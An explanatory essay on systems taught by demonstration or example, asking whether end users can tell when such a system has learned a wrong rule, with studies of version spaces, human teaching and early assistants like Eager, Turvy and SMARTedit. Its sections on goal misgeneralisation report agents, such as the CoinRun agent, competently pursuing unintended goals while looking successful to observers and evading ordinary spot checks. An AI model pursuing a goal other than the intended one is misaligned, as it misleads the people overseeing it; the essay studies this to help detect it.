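# Can End Users Tell When a System Taught by Demonstration Has Learned the Wrong Rule?

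## How a system can learn the wrong rule from correct demonstrations

In programming by demonstration, a user teaches a computer a procedure by performing it once or a few times. The system records what the user does and infers a general rule for new cases. In a close variant, programming by example, the user supplies inputs together with the outputs they should produce. Both are mainly for end users, people who use a system for their own purposes and have no training in programming or machine learning. People now train classifiers, robot controllers and AI agents in similar ways. All of these systems have to infer a rule from examples, and they can infer the wrong one even when the user has made no mistake.

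*Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) describes a user who opens a newly created file called expenses.doc while the system records. The action fits the instructions "open the file named expenses.doc" and "open the most recently created file" equally well.

Suppose the user saves a fresh expense report every month under a new name and always wants the newest. "Open the most recently created file" is then the intended rule, the one the user wants the system to follow. If the system has stored the file name instead, that is the learned rule, the one it in fact follows after teaching, whether or not anyone can read it. Here the learned rule is a wrong rule: it agrees with the intended rule on the demonstration and differs from it elsewhere. Both belong to the candidate rules, meaning all the rules the system could learn that fit the demonstration.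 On the day of the recording they open the same document. A month later they open different ones, and that makes the later occasion a separating case, a situation in which two candidate rules give different results. (Research papers usually call it a distinguishing input.)

### Why several candidates remain

The set of candidate rules is called the version space. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes a method that keeps every rule consistent with the examples so far and removes those that a new example contradicts. Mitchell applied it to a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy, and Lau and colleagues applied it to recorded user actions. In their text-editing setting, a user moves the cursor from the start of line 5 to the start of line 6. This example removes "move to line 7" but keeps both "move to the next line" and "move to the beginning of line 6". Going on from line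 6 to line 7 would remove "move to the beginning of line 6". Repeating the first move a hundred times would remove nothing more, because an example eliminates a rule only if that rule gives a different result from the user's action.

A few correct examples can leave many rules possible. Suppose a rule answers yes or no based on three facts about a file: whether it is the newest, whether it is in a certain folder, and whether its name contains "expenses". These facts distinguish 2³ = 8 kinds of file, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Examples of five different kinds fix five of the eight answers, which leaves 2³ = 8 possible rules. For each unseen kind of file, four of those rules give yes and four give no. With m facts and n different examples, 2^(2^m − n) rules remain. Poole and Mackworth (2023) use this construction in the textbook section *7.6 Limitations* to argue that nobody can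 learn from data alone, because the examples favour no answer about unseen cases unless some rules are more likely than others to begin with.

Real systems face far larger sets, with up to 10⁵⁰ candidate programs according to *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017). Users give few examples to narrow the set. The people in Lau and colleagues' study did not want to demonstrate more than one or two rounds of a task. The teacher also normally picks the examples, so an example that distinguishes between the candidates is included only if the teacher happens to choose it.

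When several rules fit the demonstrations, the system's built-in preferences determine which one it learns. Designers make part of this choice before any teaching, when they fix which rules the system can represent. A plain macro recorder, which replays keystrokes, cannot express "insert the next number", so no demonstration of numbering a list will teach it that rule. The system then ranks the rules that it can represent and that fit the demonstrations, and picks the top one. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, describes ambiguity as the main obstacle in programming by example, and favouring the "simplest" or "most likely" program as a standard answer to it. This is often sensible, but *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems* (2023) points out that short and simple programs need not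 be the ones users mean. Which rule counts as simplest also depends on how the designers chose to describe the data. Poole and Mackworth show that a rule that is a single term in one vocabulary can need a large decision tree in another. A user who doesn't know the designers' vocabulary is unlikely to predict which rule the system will pick.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

The standard example of a trained agent learning the wrong rule comes from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play the game using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts its policy, the mapping from situations to actions. The agent received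 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent with the coin in random reachable spots, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, getting past the obstacles on the way.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a learned system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. CoinRun correctly rewarded only getting the coin, but "go right" earned the same points as "get the coin" in every training level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) extends the idea to learning systems of any kind and identifies the same cause, which is correct feedback that fits more than one goal.

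A failure of competence looks different, and Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner smoothly around every obstacle, even though its input included the penalties it was accumulating, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

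An observer can spot the stuck agent in almost any run, even without knowing exactly what it was supposed to do. The other error appears only in separating cases, and even those runs mostly look successful because the agent moves quickly, avoids hazards and reaches a destination. To catch the error, the observer has to ignore how skilled the agent looks and compare the outcome with the intention. Chance makes this harder. A moved coin sometimes lies on the route to the right-hand wall, so an agent that ignores coins still collects some of them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect in small mazes and found that an agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible one in about 20% of runs.

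Neural networks also have built-in biases, which are harder to predict than a ranking by program length. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a bias towards colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version and traced the behaviour to which of the image's red, green and blue channels an agent happened to use for detecting the line, a detail a human viewer would be unlikely to consider. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, some agents chose the gem and others the line, although they differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026)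 reports that, across 108 agents in a different set of mazes, shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour did, and goals from an earlier stage of training persisted after a later stage had rewarded something else. All these results come from toy mazes, but they make it doubtful that anyone could work out the learned goal from the training task alone.

The CoinRun agent learned from reward over a huge number of attempts, whereas an end user's system may learn from just two recorded demonstrations. In both settings, the teaching signal is correct wherever it applies but gives no information about any other situation. More than one rule fits the signal, and built-in preferences determine which one the system learns. Langosco and colleagues compare their problem to inferring a person's goals from observed behaviour, where several goals can explain the same actions.

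*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a classic example from driving. If the recorded images include the dashboard, the brake light is a good predictor that the driver will be braking a moment later. A system imitating the driver can therefore learn to brake whenever the light is already on, rather than in response to the actual cause, a hazard on the road. Shah and colleagues report a case with a language model, which they taught through ten worked examples of evaluating sums such as x + y − 3. Every example contained exactly two unknown values, which the model had to ask the user for. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?". It had learned to ask at least one question before answering, and it did so even though the written instructions called for an answer once all values were known.

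### From a separating case to a repaired rule

For an end user to detect a wrong rule in use, four things have to happen in order.

1. A separating case must occur.
2. The user must see it.
3. The user must recognise the result as wrong.
4. The user must blame the rule and not a chance slip.

The expenses macro can fail at any of them. If no new report appears, both rules keep opening the same file. If the macro attaches the file to an email without displaying it, the user may never look. If last month's report has the same layout as this month's, the user will not be able to tell them apart at a glance. A user who notices the old figures may conclude that the new report was never saved properly and run the macro again.

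Some evidence suggests that the third step should not be taken for granted. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who blurs every face in a photo except her own. The edit also fits "blur everyone who is not smiling" and "blur everyone who is not blonde". Tools that try to determine which rule the user intends often pick an input on which the possible rules give different results, then ask the user for the correct output. In the study, 18 computer science students answered questions of this kind after receiving a description of the task and an example. They were correct 64.1% of the time overall, and about 58% of the time on image tasks, where they overlooked or misidentified objects. When the tool instead described the situation in words and offered a few possible outcomes to choose from, accuracy rose to 88.5%. Producing an output is harder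 than judging one, so these figures probably understate how well people recognise a wrong result. However, the students could program and had the intended rule in writing, and end users usually have neither advantage.

An inspection tool, meaning anything that shows the user what the system learned, can help at different points in this chain. A generated test case supplies the separating case that ordinary use has not yet produced. A replay lets the user see that case. A readable program lets a user who can understand it skip the first two steps.

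Noticing that something is wrong is also a smaller achievement than naming the wrong rule. Anyone who saw the CoinRun agent run past a coin could tell that it was not after coins. But "move right" and "move to the wall" both fitted what it did, and Langosco and colleagues needed a further experiment to decide between them. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 runs that reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. Looking inside the system would have pointed to the other answer, because the component that estimates how promising a situation is gave its highest scores when the agent was touching the wall. So even experts with full access can misname a rule if they inspect the wrong part. (Naming an agent's goal is a task that researchers have also set to people shown Ms. Pac-Man agents.)

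Correcting a wrong rule does not always require knowing exactly what the rule is. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun error, whichever of the two descriptions was right. Other wrong rules are harder to remove. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents, trained by reward, that chose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt. This habit largely disappeared only when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time, which took far more counterexamples than CoinRun needed.

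Repairing a system taught by demonstration can require finding out which demonstrations caused the fault. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports on a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, sideways or upright depending on whether another book lay on top. Most of the sideways pulls had been recorded against a white background, and against white the robot often pulled sideways even when there was a book on top, which then fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after an algorithm identified the demonstrations responsible and the researchers rebalanced the set. An end user would have had to suspect the background. In some designs, adding demonstrations cannot help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) analyses a robot controller that can reproduce the demonstrations exactly by copying part of its input, so this shortcut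 fits the demonstrations however many there are.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

The obvious precaution is to test the system on some new cases before trusting it. The chance that this exposes a wrong rule depends on how often that rule and the intended one give different results. Suppose they differ in a share d of cases, and the user draws n cases independently at random and judges each correctly. Each check misses the error with probability 1 − d, so all n checks miss it with probability (1 − d)^n, and the user catches it with probability 1 − (1 − d)^n.

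| Share of cases in which the rules differ (d) | Chance that 20 checks catch the error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

Twenty checks is a lot to ask of someone who wanted to save time, and at d = 2% they would still miss the error about two times out of three. For small d, a user needs roughly 3/d checks to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

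These figures assume that the later steps of detection always succeed. If the user recognises a wrong result only with probability r, then d × r replaces d in the formula. If r is set to the students' 64.1%, purely as an illustration, a user at d = 2% has a 23% chance of catching the error in 20 checks and needs 233 checks for a 95% chance. At the same d, a user who recognises every wrong result but dismisses the first as a slip, and blames the rule only after a second, has about a 6% chance of detecting the wrong rule within 20 checks.

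The value of d in the formula depends on where the checks come from as well as on the two rules. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call the share of separating cases α in training and β in deployment. They prove that ordinary reward training can end with the wrong goal if α is no larger than the shortfall from the best possible score at which training stops. An agent that fails in every separating case loses at most a share α of the achievable reward, so training that tolerates a loss of that size can stop without correcting it. When a person spot-checks the system on cases like the demonstrations, d equals α, which may be zero, but the damage in later use depends on β, which may be close to one. In CoinRun, for example, checking a thousand ordinary levels would not have exposed the wrong rule, because the coin is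 at the right-hand end in all of them.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) cites experiments with driving policies that received the car's recent path as an extra input. These policies predicted held-out human driving better than policies without that input, but drove much worse. Someone choosing between the two by their accuracy on the held-out recordings would have picked the one that drove worse. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes more generally that machine learning models that perform alike on familiar data can behave quite differently on other data, so performance on familiar data is an unreliable basis for choosing among them.

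Barnaby and colleagues tested existing tools that question the user until all remaining candidate programs agree on a fixed set of inputs. Even with a simulated user who answered every question correctly, the tools ended with the wrong program about a quarter of the time on table and document tasks, mostly because the remaining programs agreed on every input in the set but differed on inputs outside it.

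A deliberately built test case can expose a wrong rule that a long run of random cases may miss. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) tests robots that follow verbal instructions after training in which each task always came with its own irrelevant visual cue. The test pairs the instruction for one task with the cue for another. A policy that follows the instruction does the first task, while a policy that follows the cue attempts the second, so every case is a separating case and d is 1. But whoever builds such a test must already suspect the cue.

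## How people choose examples when they teach a machine

A user who suspects that the machine may learn a particular wrong rule can choose an example that excludes it, but most people who teach a machine have no such suspicion. *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?* (Hocquette, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the examples people choose without guidance are enough for a machine to learn the intended rule. They often weren't, even though the rules were simple.

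### Six rules about lists

The researchers recruited 39 people by email. Fourteen had no computer science background, which makes them the closest to end users. The other 25 had studied computer science but had no expertise in machine learning or program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples or other descriptions. Each participant read one-sentence descriptions of six rules for handling lists of numbers. For each rule, they typed up to ten examples, each with an input and its correct output. The researchers asked them to give as few examples as they thought a computer would need, in the most informative order. Participants did not see what any system learned from their examples.

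The researchers then trained five program synthesisers on every set of examples. Three search for a logical program that fits the examples, one models human-like learning, and the last is DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a language model trained on code. They ran the resulting programs on 2,000 new cases and kept only the best score. This favours the participants, since a user with one real tool cannot pick the best of five results. The baseline score was 50%.

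| Rule to teach | Average accuracy, no computer science background | Average accuracy, computer science background |
|---|---|---|
| Return the last element | 89% | 93% |
| Count the elements | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number at the end | 95% | 95% |
| Return the largest element | 96% | 79% |
| Remove the first k elements | 92% | 66% |
| Decide whether the list is sorted | 85% | 74% |

For comparison, a researcher who knew the five systems wrote a set of examples for each rule. At least one system learned every rule perfectly from these examples.

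Hocquette and colleagues point out that most sets of examples led either to a perfect program or to one at the 50% baseline, so an average of 89% does not mean that each program was nearly right. The figures for "last element" are about what one would expect if eleven of the fourteen people had taught the rule perfectly and three had failed completely.

None of the 14 people without a computer science background taught the sorted-list rule perfectly, but seven of them got a program that was right at least 90% of the time. A few spot checks can easily miss the errors in such a program. Among the 25 people with a computer science background, ten reached 90% and three reached 100%.

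Computer science training gave no measurable advantage on any of the six rules. Some participants taught a different rule, for instance by keeping the first k elements instead of removing them. When the researchers left out sets containing errors, participants without this training did significantly better at teaching "remove the first k elements" (99% against 69%).

Participants also gave more examples than the expert. For "largest element", the expert needed three, while both groups averaged between six and seven. But the expert's lists had 0, 12 and 14 elements, while at least three-quarters of the participants' lists had fewer than seven. Participants preferred small numbers that varied little. Short lists of small numbers are easy to type, but they contain more accidental patterns that a system could pick up.

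For the participants closest to end users, the results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that even randomly generated examples teach better than human ones. These participants' first two examples did significantly worse than two random lists of up to 100 elements, which hardly anyone would type by hand. With all ten examples, the difference was significant only for the computer science group, and only against random lists about as long as the participants' own.

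### The sorted-list example

One participant taught "sorted in ascending order" with four correct examples. A system learned to compare only the first two numbers. The last row below adds an example that distinguishes this rule from the intended one.

| List | Intended rule: the whole list is in ascending order | Learned rule: the second number is at least as large as the first |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | yes | yes |
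| [0, 0, 0, 0, 1] | yes | yes |
| [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] | no | no |
| [1, 0, 0, 0, 0] | no | no |
| [1, 2, 0] | no | yes |

This wrong rule fails often on random lists. If five different numbers come in random order, the chance that they are sorted is 1 in 120, but the chance that the second exceeds the first is 1 in 2. The two rules therefore disagree on about 49% of such lists, and five random checks would have a 97% chance of exposing the error. But both rules accept every list that rises from start to finish and reject every list that falls from start to finish, so a teacher who checks the system only with lists like these would never see a mistake.

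Another participant, from the group without a computer science background, gave [1, 3, 6, 9, 14, 18], [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and [0, 1] as sorted, and [3, 1, 12, 2, 7] as unsorted. The unsorted list is usefully irregular, but every sorted list starts with 0 or 1. A system learned that a list is sorted if its first number is below 2, so it would reject [5, 6, 7].

Teaching "last element" went wrong in a similar way. A participant gave two lists of four elements each, and a system learned to return the fourth element, which was simpler to express in its programming language than "last". The expert's set included a single list of six elements. "Return the sixth element" also fitted that list, but it was more complicated to express than "return the last element", so the system ranked the intended rule higher. A teacher who knows nothing about the ranking could use two lists of different lengths, such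 as four and six elements with no repeated numbers, because no fixed position counted from the start gives the last element of both.

### Why teachers do not notice the gap

A teacher who has the rule "sorted" in mind sees four correct examples of it. To see what is missing, she has to think of a rule other than her own that gives the same answers. A classic experiment on reasoning suggests that people find this difficult.

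Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. To discover it, they wrote down more sets of three numbers, and after each set the experimenter told them whether it conformed. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most students first thought of something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". They tried sets that fitted their idea, heard that each one conformed, and announced the wrong rule. Only six students were right at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, many of which conflicted with their earlier ideas, while the students who were wrong at first had tried fewer than four. When students heard that a rule was wrong, the next set they wrote still fitted that rule more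 than half the time.

Psychologists often describe this behaviour as confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, instead call it a positive test strategy, meaning that people test cases in which they expect the answer to be yes. Whether this strategy can expose an error depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. If the hypothesis is too narrow, as in Wason's task, every case that fits it also fits the true rule, so positive tests cannot reveal the error. If it is too broad, only positive tests can reveal the error. If the two rules partly overlap, either positive or negative tests can.

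Positive testing, or trying cases that the hypothesis covers, is often sensible. Suppose the hypothesis and the true rule each cover a share p of all cases. Then the hypothesis wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. If a positive test exposes the error with probability z₊ and a negative test does so with probability z₋, then p × z₊ = (1 − p) × z₋. When p is 10%, a positive test is nine times as likely to expose the error as a negative test. Klayman and Ha argue that people mostly investigate uncommon things, such as a disease, so positive testing usually works well for them.

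The same analysis applies to a user checking what a machine has learned. Her hypothesis is that the system accepts exactly the sorted lists. In the four-example case, the system accepts every sorted list and many unsorted ones, so her hypothesis is too narrow, as in Wason's task. No sorted list can reveal the problem, but an unsorted list of five different numbers in random order has about an even chance of doing so. The two rules also cover very different shares of cases, so the argument for positive testing does not apply. If the learned rule were "first number below 2", a positive test such as [5, 6, 7] would reveal the error, because the system would reject a sorted list.

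Positive testing does not fully explain which examples people choose. The participant who gave four examples included two unsorted lists, but not one that was almost sorted. Hocquette and colleagues cite research in which people tended to start teaching with extreme examples rather than ones near the boundary between yes and no. They also cite work showing that people choose examples that represent the average and range of a category, and that this helps human learners.

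Examples meant for a person can rely on what that person already takes for granted. For *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023), researchers asked people to illustrate a text pattern with examples they might show to someone else, and checked whether another person could identify the pattern. They used 400 of the resulting sets of examples to train a synthesiser. This approach adapts the machine to the way people teach, whereas Hocquette and colleagues' expert had taught in a way that suited the machine.

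Teachers may also do better when they have a specific alternative to consider. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates consistently looked for disconfirming evidence when they only had to judge a hypothesis, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with it. Someone teaching a machine without help has the harder task, because she must think of the wrong rule before she can look for an example against it.

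### What people expect the system to need

Even when a system reports that several rules still fit, users may not know which example to add. Lee's *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example* (2017) describes an online study, first written up with Casey Dugan and Benjamin Bederson, of what inexperienced users did in this situation. Participants filled in a table with inputs, outputs and any intermediate steps. The system looked for an operation to explain each step and reported how many it had found. Of the 161 people who started, only 30 finished, and 84% of those had no programming knowledge or knew only basic concepts.

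Lee sorted these 30 people's mistakes into seven types. A mistake was critical if it remained when the participant gave up on the task.

| Type of mistake | Times found | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a step the system needed | 92 | 30 |
| Examples that fitted several operations | 29 | 11 |
| Inconsistent or unsupported values | 28 | 8 |
| Unnecessary steps | 15 | 5 |
| Formulas in place of example values | 11 | 7 |
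| A wrong program although each step had one operation | 3 | 2 |
| Empty examples | 2 | 0 |

(These counts add up to 180, although Lee gives a total of 246.) Most of the mistakes stopped the system from finding any program, a failure users can see. The ambiguous examples are closer to the problem of wrong rules. One task was to keep the numbers not divisible by 4, and the supplied example turned 1, 4, 5 into 1, 5, which also fits "keep the odd numbers". Adding a 2 to the input separates the two rules, because 2 is even but not divisible by 4. Eight participants needed several attempts to find such an example, and three of them gave up. In a sorting task, the supplied example turned 1, −1 into −1, 1, which also fits "reverse the list".

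Five participants showed a different misunderstanding by typing formulas such as "Input+1" or "are>2" into cells where the system accepted only example values. They had described the operation correctly, and a person would have understood them.

Jayagopal, Lubin and Chasins (2022), in *Exploring the Learnability of Program Synthesizers by Novice Programmers*, found further mismatches when they watched 22 students use five synthesis tools. The students were in their second semester of computer science, so they were novice programmers, not strictly end users. Many assumed that more examples would always give a better result. One student using Regae, a tool that infers text patterns, entered five largely repetitive examples and got a wrong pattern. The student added ten more, and the tool timed out. Another thought they had to supply an example "for every possible input". A third gave a long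 list of correct examples, missed some unusual cases, and wondered whether each letter of the alphabet needed its own example.

Repetitive examples don't rule out any more candidate rules, and in some tools they also slow the search. The students were unlikely to discover this because failed runs usually came with no explanation. One tool failed to learn how to reverse text from the example "Augusta Ada King" but succeeded with "John Doe", and neither the student nor the researchers knew why.

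Success could mislead the students too. One student reused a step from an earlier task, and the tool produced code for it. The student took this as progress, although the step didn't help with the new task. When a later step failed, the student examined that step and ignored the real cause. In most cases, however, the students inspected the code they received, sometimes tracing it by hand or looking for counterexamples. Jayagopal and colleagues saw no fundamental misreading of the code and suspect this was because their participants, unlike end users, could program.

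### Whether feedback or a stronger model would solve the problem

One objection to the study of list rules is that its participants could not see the system's answers. Someone who saw the system call [1, 2, 0] sorted could correct it with one more example. Hocquette and colleagues accept this and limit their conclusion to teaching without interaction. But seeing the system's answers helps only if they reveal the mistake, and its answers about tidy lists would have looked correct.

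Lee's results on feedback are mixed. In the study that 30 people finished, some participants saw only how many operations the system had found, while others also got advice on what might be wrong with their examples. Averaged over the five main tasks, the success rate was about 45% without the advice and 88% with it. The difference is large, but the people who dropped out may have differed between the groups, and Lee had no records of what they did.

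A follow-up with 133 people did record dropouts and found no significant effect of advice on how many tasks people reached or completed. Lee suggests that the newer interface may have contained too much information, or that its other features, such as a list of candidate operations to choose from, may have weakened the effect.

The follow-up also asked those who finished whether their programs would work on a wider range of inputs. In the three groups that received advice, more than 60% gave a positive answer. Only 40 people responded, and Lee did not compare their answers with how well the programs worked. The figures therefore show how confident users were, but not their calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right.

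The accuracies in the study of list rules are a poor guide to how current language models would do on its six rules. The researchers used a small model with 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), partly because it could run offline, and far more capable models now exist. "Sorted" is one of the most familiar ideas in computing, so a strong model given [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] as accepted and [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] as rejected will probably guess the rule at once, and the same goes for "last element".

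Such a model adds knowledge of what people usually mean. Suppose a clerk wants to check that the invoice numbers in a list rise and never repeat. She gives [101, 102, 103] as a correct list and [103, 101, 102] as a faulty one. Her examples fit both her own rule and the ordinary meaning of "sorted", which allows repeats. The two rules differ on [101, 102, 102]. A model that relies on common usage has good reason to accept that list, but the clerk's rule rejects it.

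Probability theory makes the limit precise. If rules A and B make the examples equally likely, then

P(A | examples) / P(B | examples) = P(A) / P(B).

The examples don't change the odds between A and B. If 95 out of 100 people who give such examples want A, a system that always chooses A learns the right rule for those 95 and the wrong rule for the other five. Better knowledge of which rules are common reduces the total number of errors, but the remaining errors fall on people with unusual needs. The examples would change the odds if people who want B tended to choose different ones, and a model trained on human teaching could use that difference. But a clerk who has never thought of repeats as a separate issue will probably choose the same examples as everyone else. For the system to learn her rule, she has to show it a repeated number, tell it that repeats are errors, or answer a question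 about them.

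## Early desktop assistants that showed their guesses: Eager, Turvy and SMARTedit

Several desktop assistants of the 1990s and 2000s formed a rule after one or two demonstrations and showed the user what it would do next. They relied on users noticing mistakes they had not anticipated. For example, a clerk who has never thought about repeated invoice numbers may still notice when a system is about to handle one wrongly.

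### Eager: highlighting the next action

*Eager* (Cypher, 1991) describes an assistant that watched what people did in HyperCard, a Macintosh program for building stacks of on-screen cards. When Eager detected a repeated pattern, it displayed an icon and highlighted in green the button, menu item or text it expected the user to choose next. Eager never asked questions, but if the user chose something else, it used that choice to revise its rule.

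Cypher's later chapter, also titled *Eager*, follows a user who is listing the subjects of a stack of messages.

1. The user copies the subject of the first message, types "1. " in a list and pastes the subject after it.
2. The user does the same for the second message, this time typing "2. ".
3. The user opens the third message. The icon appears, and the subject turns green before the user selects it.
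4. The user copies the subject and returns to the list, where Eager correctly predicts "3. " and then the paste.
5. At the fourth message the prediction is right again. The user clicks the icon and chooses "Finish The Task", and Eager writes a program that handles the remaining messages.

If the first two subjects had instead both been two words long and Eager had learned to copy two words, only two words of a longer subject would have turned green. The user would have seen the mistake before it affected the list.

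Eager does not help with the first step of detection, because the user still has to come across a separating case during her normal work. It helps most with the second and third steps, because the guess appears where she is already looking, just as she decides what to select, and she can compare it with a choice she has to make anyway. The fourth step matters less than usual, because her own choice corrects the program even if she never works out why the highlight was wrong.

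This protection lasts only while the user keeps working by hand. If a wrong rule randomly fails in one case out of ten, a user who follows the highlights for two rounds has a 19% chance of seeing it fail.

Highlights also cannot show when a program will stop. Cypher gives the example of a user who wants to delete all the documents in a folder and watches the system delete all the documents on the disk. Both rules produce the same actions through the last document in the folder, so every highlight up to that point is correct. Eager reduced this risk by stopping at the end of the first structure it was processing, such as a stack of cards.

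Cypher gave seven first-time users three repetitive tasks and told them nothing about Eager. Three clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, without following the highlights. Three others first did several more steps by hand, and their comments showed that they understood the green items as predictions. The seventh never clicked it. Some users did not realise that the icon and the highlights belonged together.

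Checking the highlights took these users no extra work, but three of the seven still skipped it. The study does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong prediction. Users performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17. Cypher planned a later field study of how people react to unwanted automations.

Cypher was most struck that all the users were uncomfortable giving up control when Eager took over, though evidently not all of them checked first. He responded with two changes, which the study did not test. Eager now saved a copy of any stack it was about to modify, which made an unnoticed error easier to undo. It also had a new mode that paused for confirmation before each action, which gave the user another chance to spot an error before it happened.

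### Turvy: saying the guess aloud

Maulsby's *The Turvy Experience* describes Turvy, an assistant that talked to its users. A researcher hidden behind a screen simulated Turvy, following rules that limited what it could infer and which words it could understand. Users taught it to reformat a bibliography by demonstrating, talking and pointing. The rules gave Turvy no concept of an author or a date, so it could learn only text patterns such as "the word before a colon".

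In one task, a user called Kate wanted to put the first author's surname and the last two digits of the year in a heading above each entry. She did the first entry herself, copying "Agre" and typing "88". Turvy then tried the others.

| Part of the list | Turvy's guess | Kate's response | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second entry, surname | The word before the first colon | Accepted it | Unchanged |
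| Second entry, year | "88" again | Wanted the last two digits at the end, and selected them | The two digits before the full stop that ends the paragraph |
| Third entry, with several authors | The last author's surname | Wanted the first author, before the comma | The word before the first comma or colon |
| "Michalski R. S." | "S." | Wanted the very first word in this case | As before, but skipping back over words that end in a full stop |
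| "Kurt van Lehn" | "Lehn" | Wanted the last two words | As before, but including the word "van" |

Turvy selected the text or announced the action before changing anything, which helped Kate with the second step of detection. She completed the third step by recognising all four errors. For the fourth step, Turvy led her from a single error to the rule behind it by asking her to show the right action and then stating a new rule.

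Kate could in principle have skipped the first two steps by objecting to the rule "the word before the first colon" as soon as she heard it, because the next entry had several authors. Instead, she accepted the rule and objected only when Turvy selected the wrong surname in that entry, which was the separating case.

The last row shows a user approving a rule that is probably still wrong. Turvy asked whether it should look for "van" exactly, and Kate hesitantly agreed, "in this case". The rule works for van Lehn but would fail for an author called de Groot. Maulsby had made Turvy guess "van" instead of any lower-case word to see what users would say. Maulsby and Witten (1997), in *Teaching Agents to Learn*, print a nearly identical dialogue with a user called Pam, in which Turvy proposes a lower-case word and gets the same hesitant answer. The two may be versions of one session, so this exchange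 is an illustration at best.

The studies were small. Four people tried a pilot version. Maulsby reports eight participants in the main experiment (three secretaries, four computer scientists and a psychology student), while Maulsby and Witten report seven. At most four of Maulsby's eight were end users in the strict sense. Each session lasted about an hour.

When users had seen an error, Turvy got the best corrections by proposing a specific guess about which feature mattered. Users almost always replied with the right feature, even when Turvy had not mentioned it. The question "What's different about this case?" often puzzled them. When Turvy pointed at the colon after a surname and asked whether it was important, pilot users thought it was about to copy the colon by mistake. *Prototyping an Intelligent Agent through Wizard of Oz* (1992), a report on the same project, concludes that such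 systems cannot expect users to identify critical features without prompting.

Users liked Turvy's early predictions because they could catch errors before these became hard to correct, and they thought it would be foolhardy to leave Turvy unsupervised. But Turvy described each search pattern only on first use and then worked silently, and users did not notice the change.

The Turvy study did not measure how often people catch a wrong rule unaided. Maulsby had planted entries on which Turvy would fail, so participants were certain to meet cases that would expose a wrong rule, and a facilitator was there to point out mistakes. Participants also knew that a person was playing Turvy, and most said that this increased their confidence in its ability to understand speech. Maulsby calls the quantitative results "rather suspect" because there were few participants and they differed greatly.

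### SMARTedit: stepping through the candidates

SMARTedit, the text editor that Lau and colleagues built, kept the whole set of candidate rules and used it to rank its predictions. In their example, a user wants to delete every comment from the source of a web page. She moves the cursor to the first comment and deletes it. SMARTedit then has several candidate rules for the cursor movement. She may have meant to move to a fixed row and column, forward a fixed number of characters, to just after the word "sample" (or its last five letters, "ample"), or to just before the characters that open a comment.

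When she presses "Step", the cursor jumps to the end of the word "example". The screen shows the rule behind this guess, "after ample", and a probability of 36%. She presses "Try another guess", and the cursor moves to the next comment, a guess with a probability of 26%. After she accepts this and the deletion that follows, SMARTedit finds the third comment with a probability of 93%. She can then press "Run program" to process the rest of the file.

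Each candidate rule has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a result is the sum of the weights of all the rules that produce it:

P(result) = Σ weight(rule), over the candidate rules that give this result.

If every candidate gives the same result, the figure is 100%, even if most of them are wrong. A low figure for the best guess means the candidates disagree, a warning that the user has reached a separating case. The figure is not a measured success rate, since the designers set the weights by rule of thumb. "Ample" came first because they had made five-character strings the most likely.

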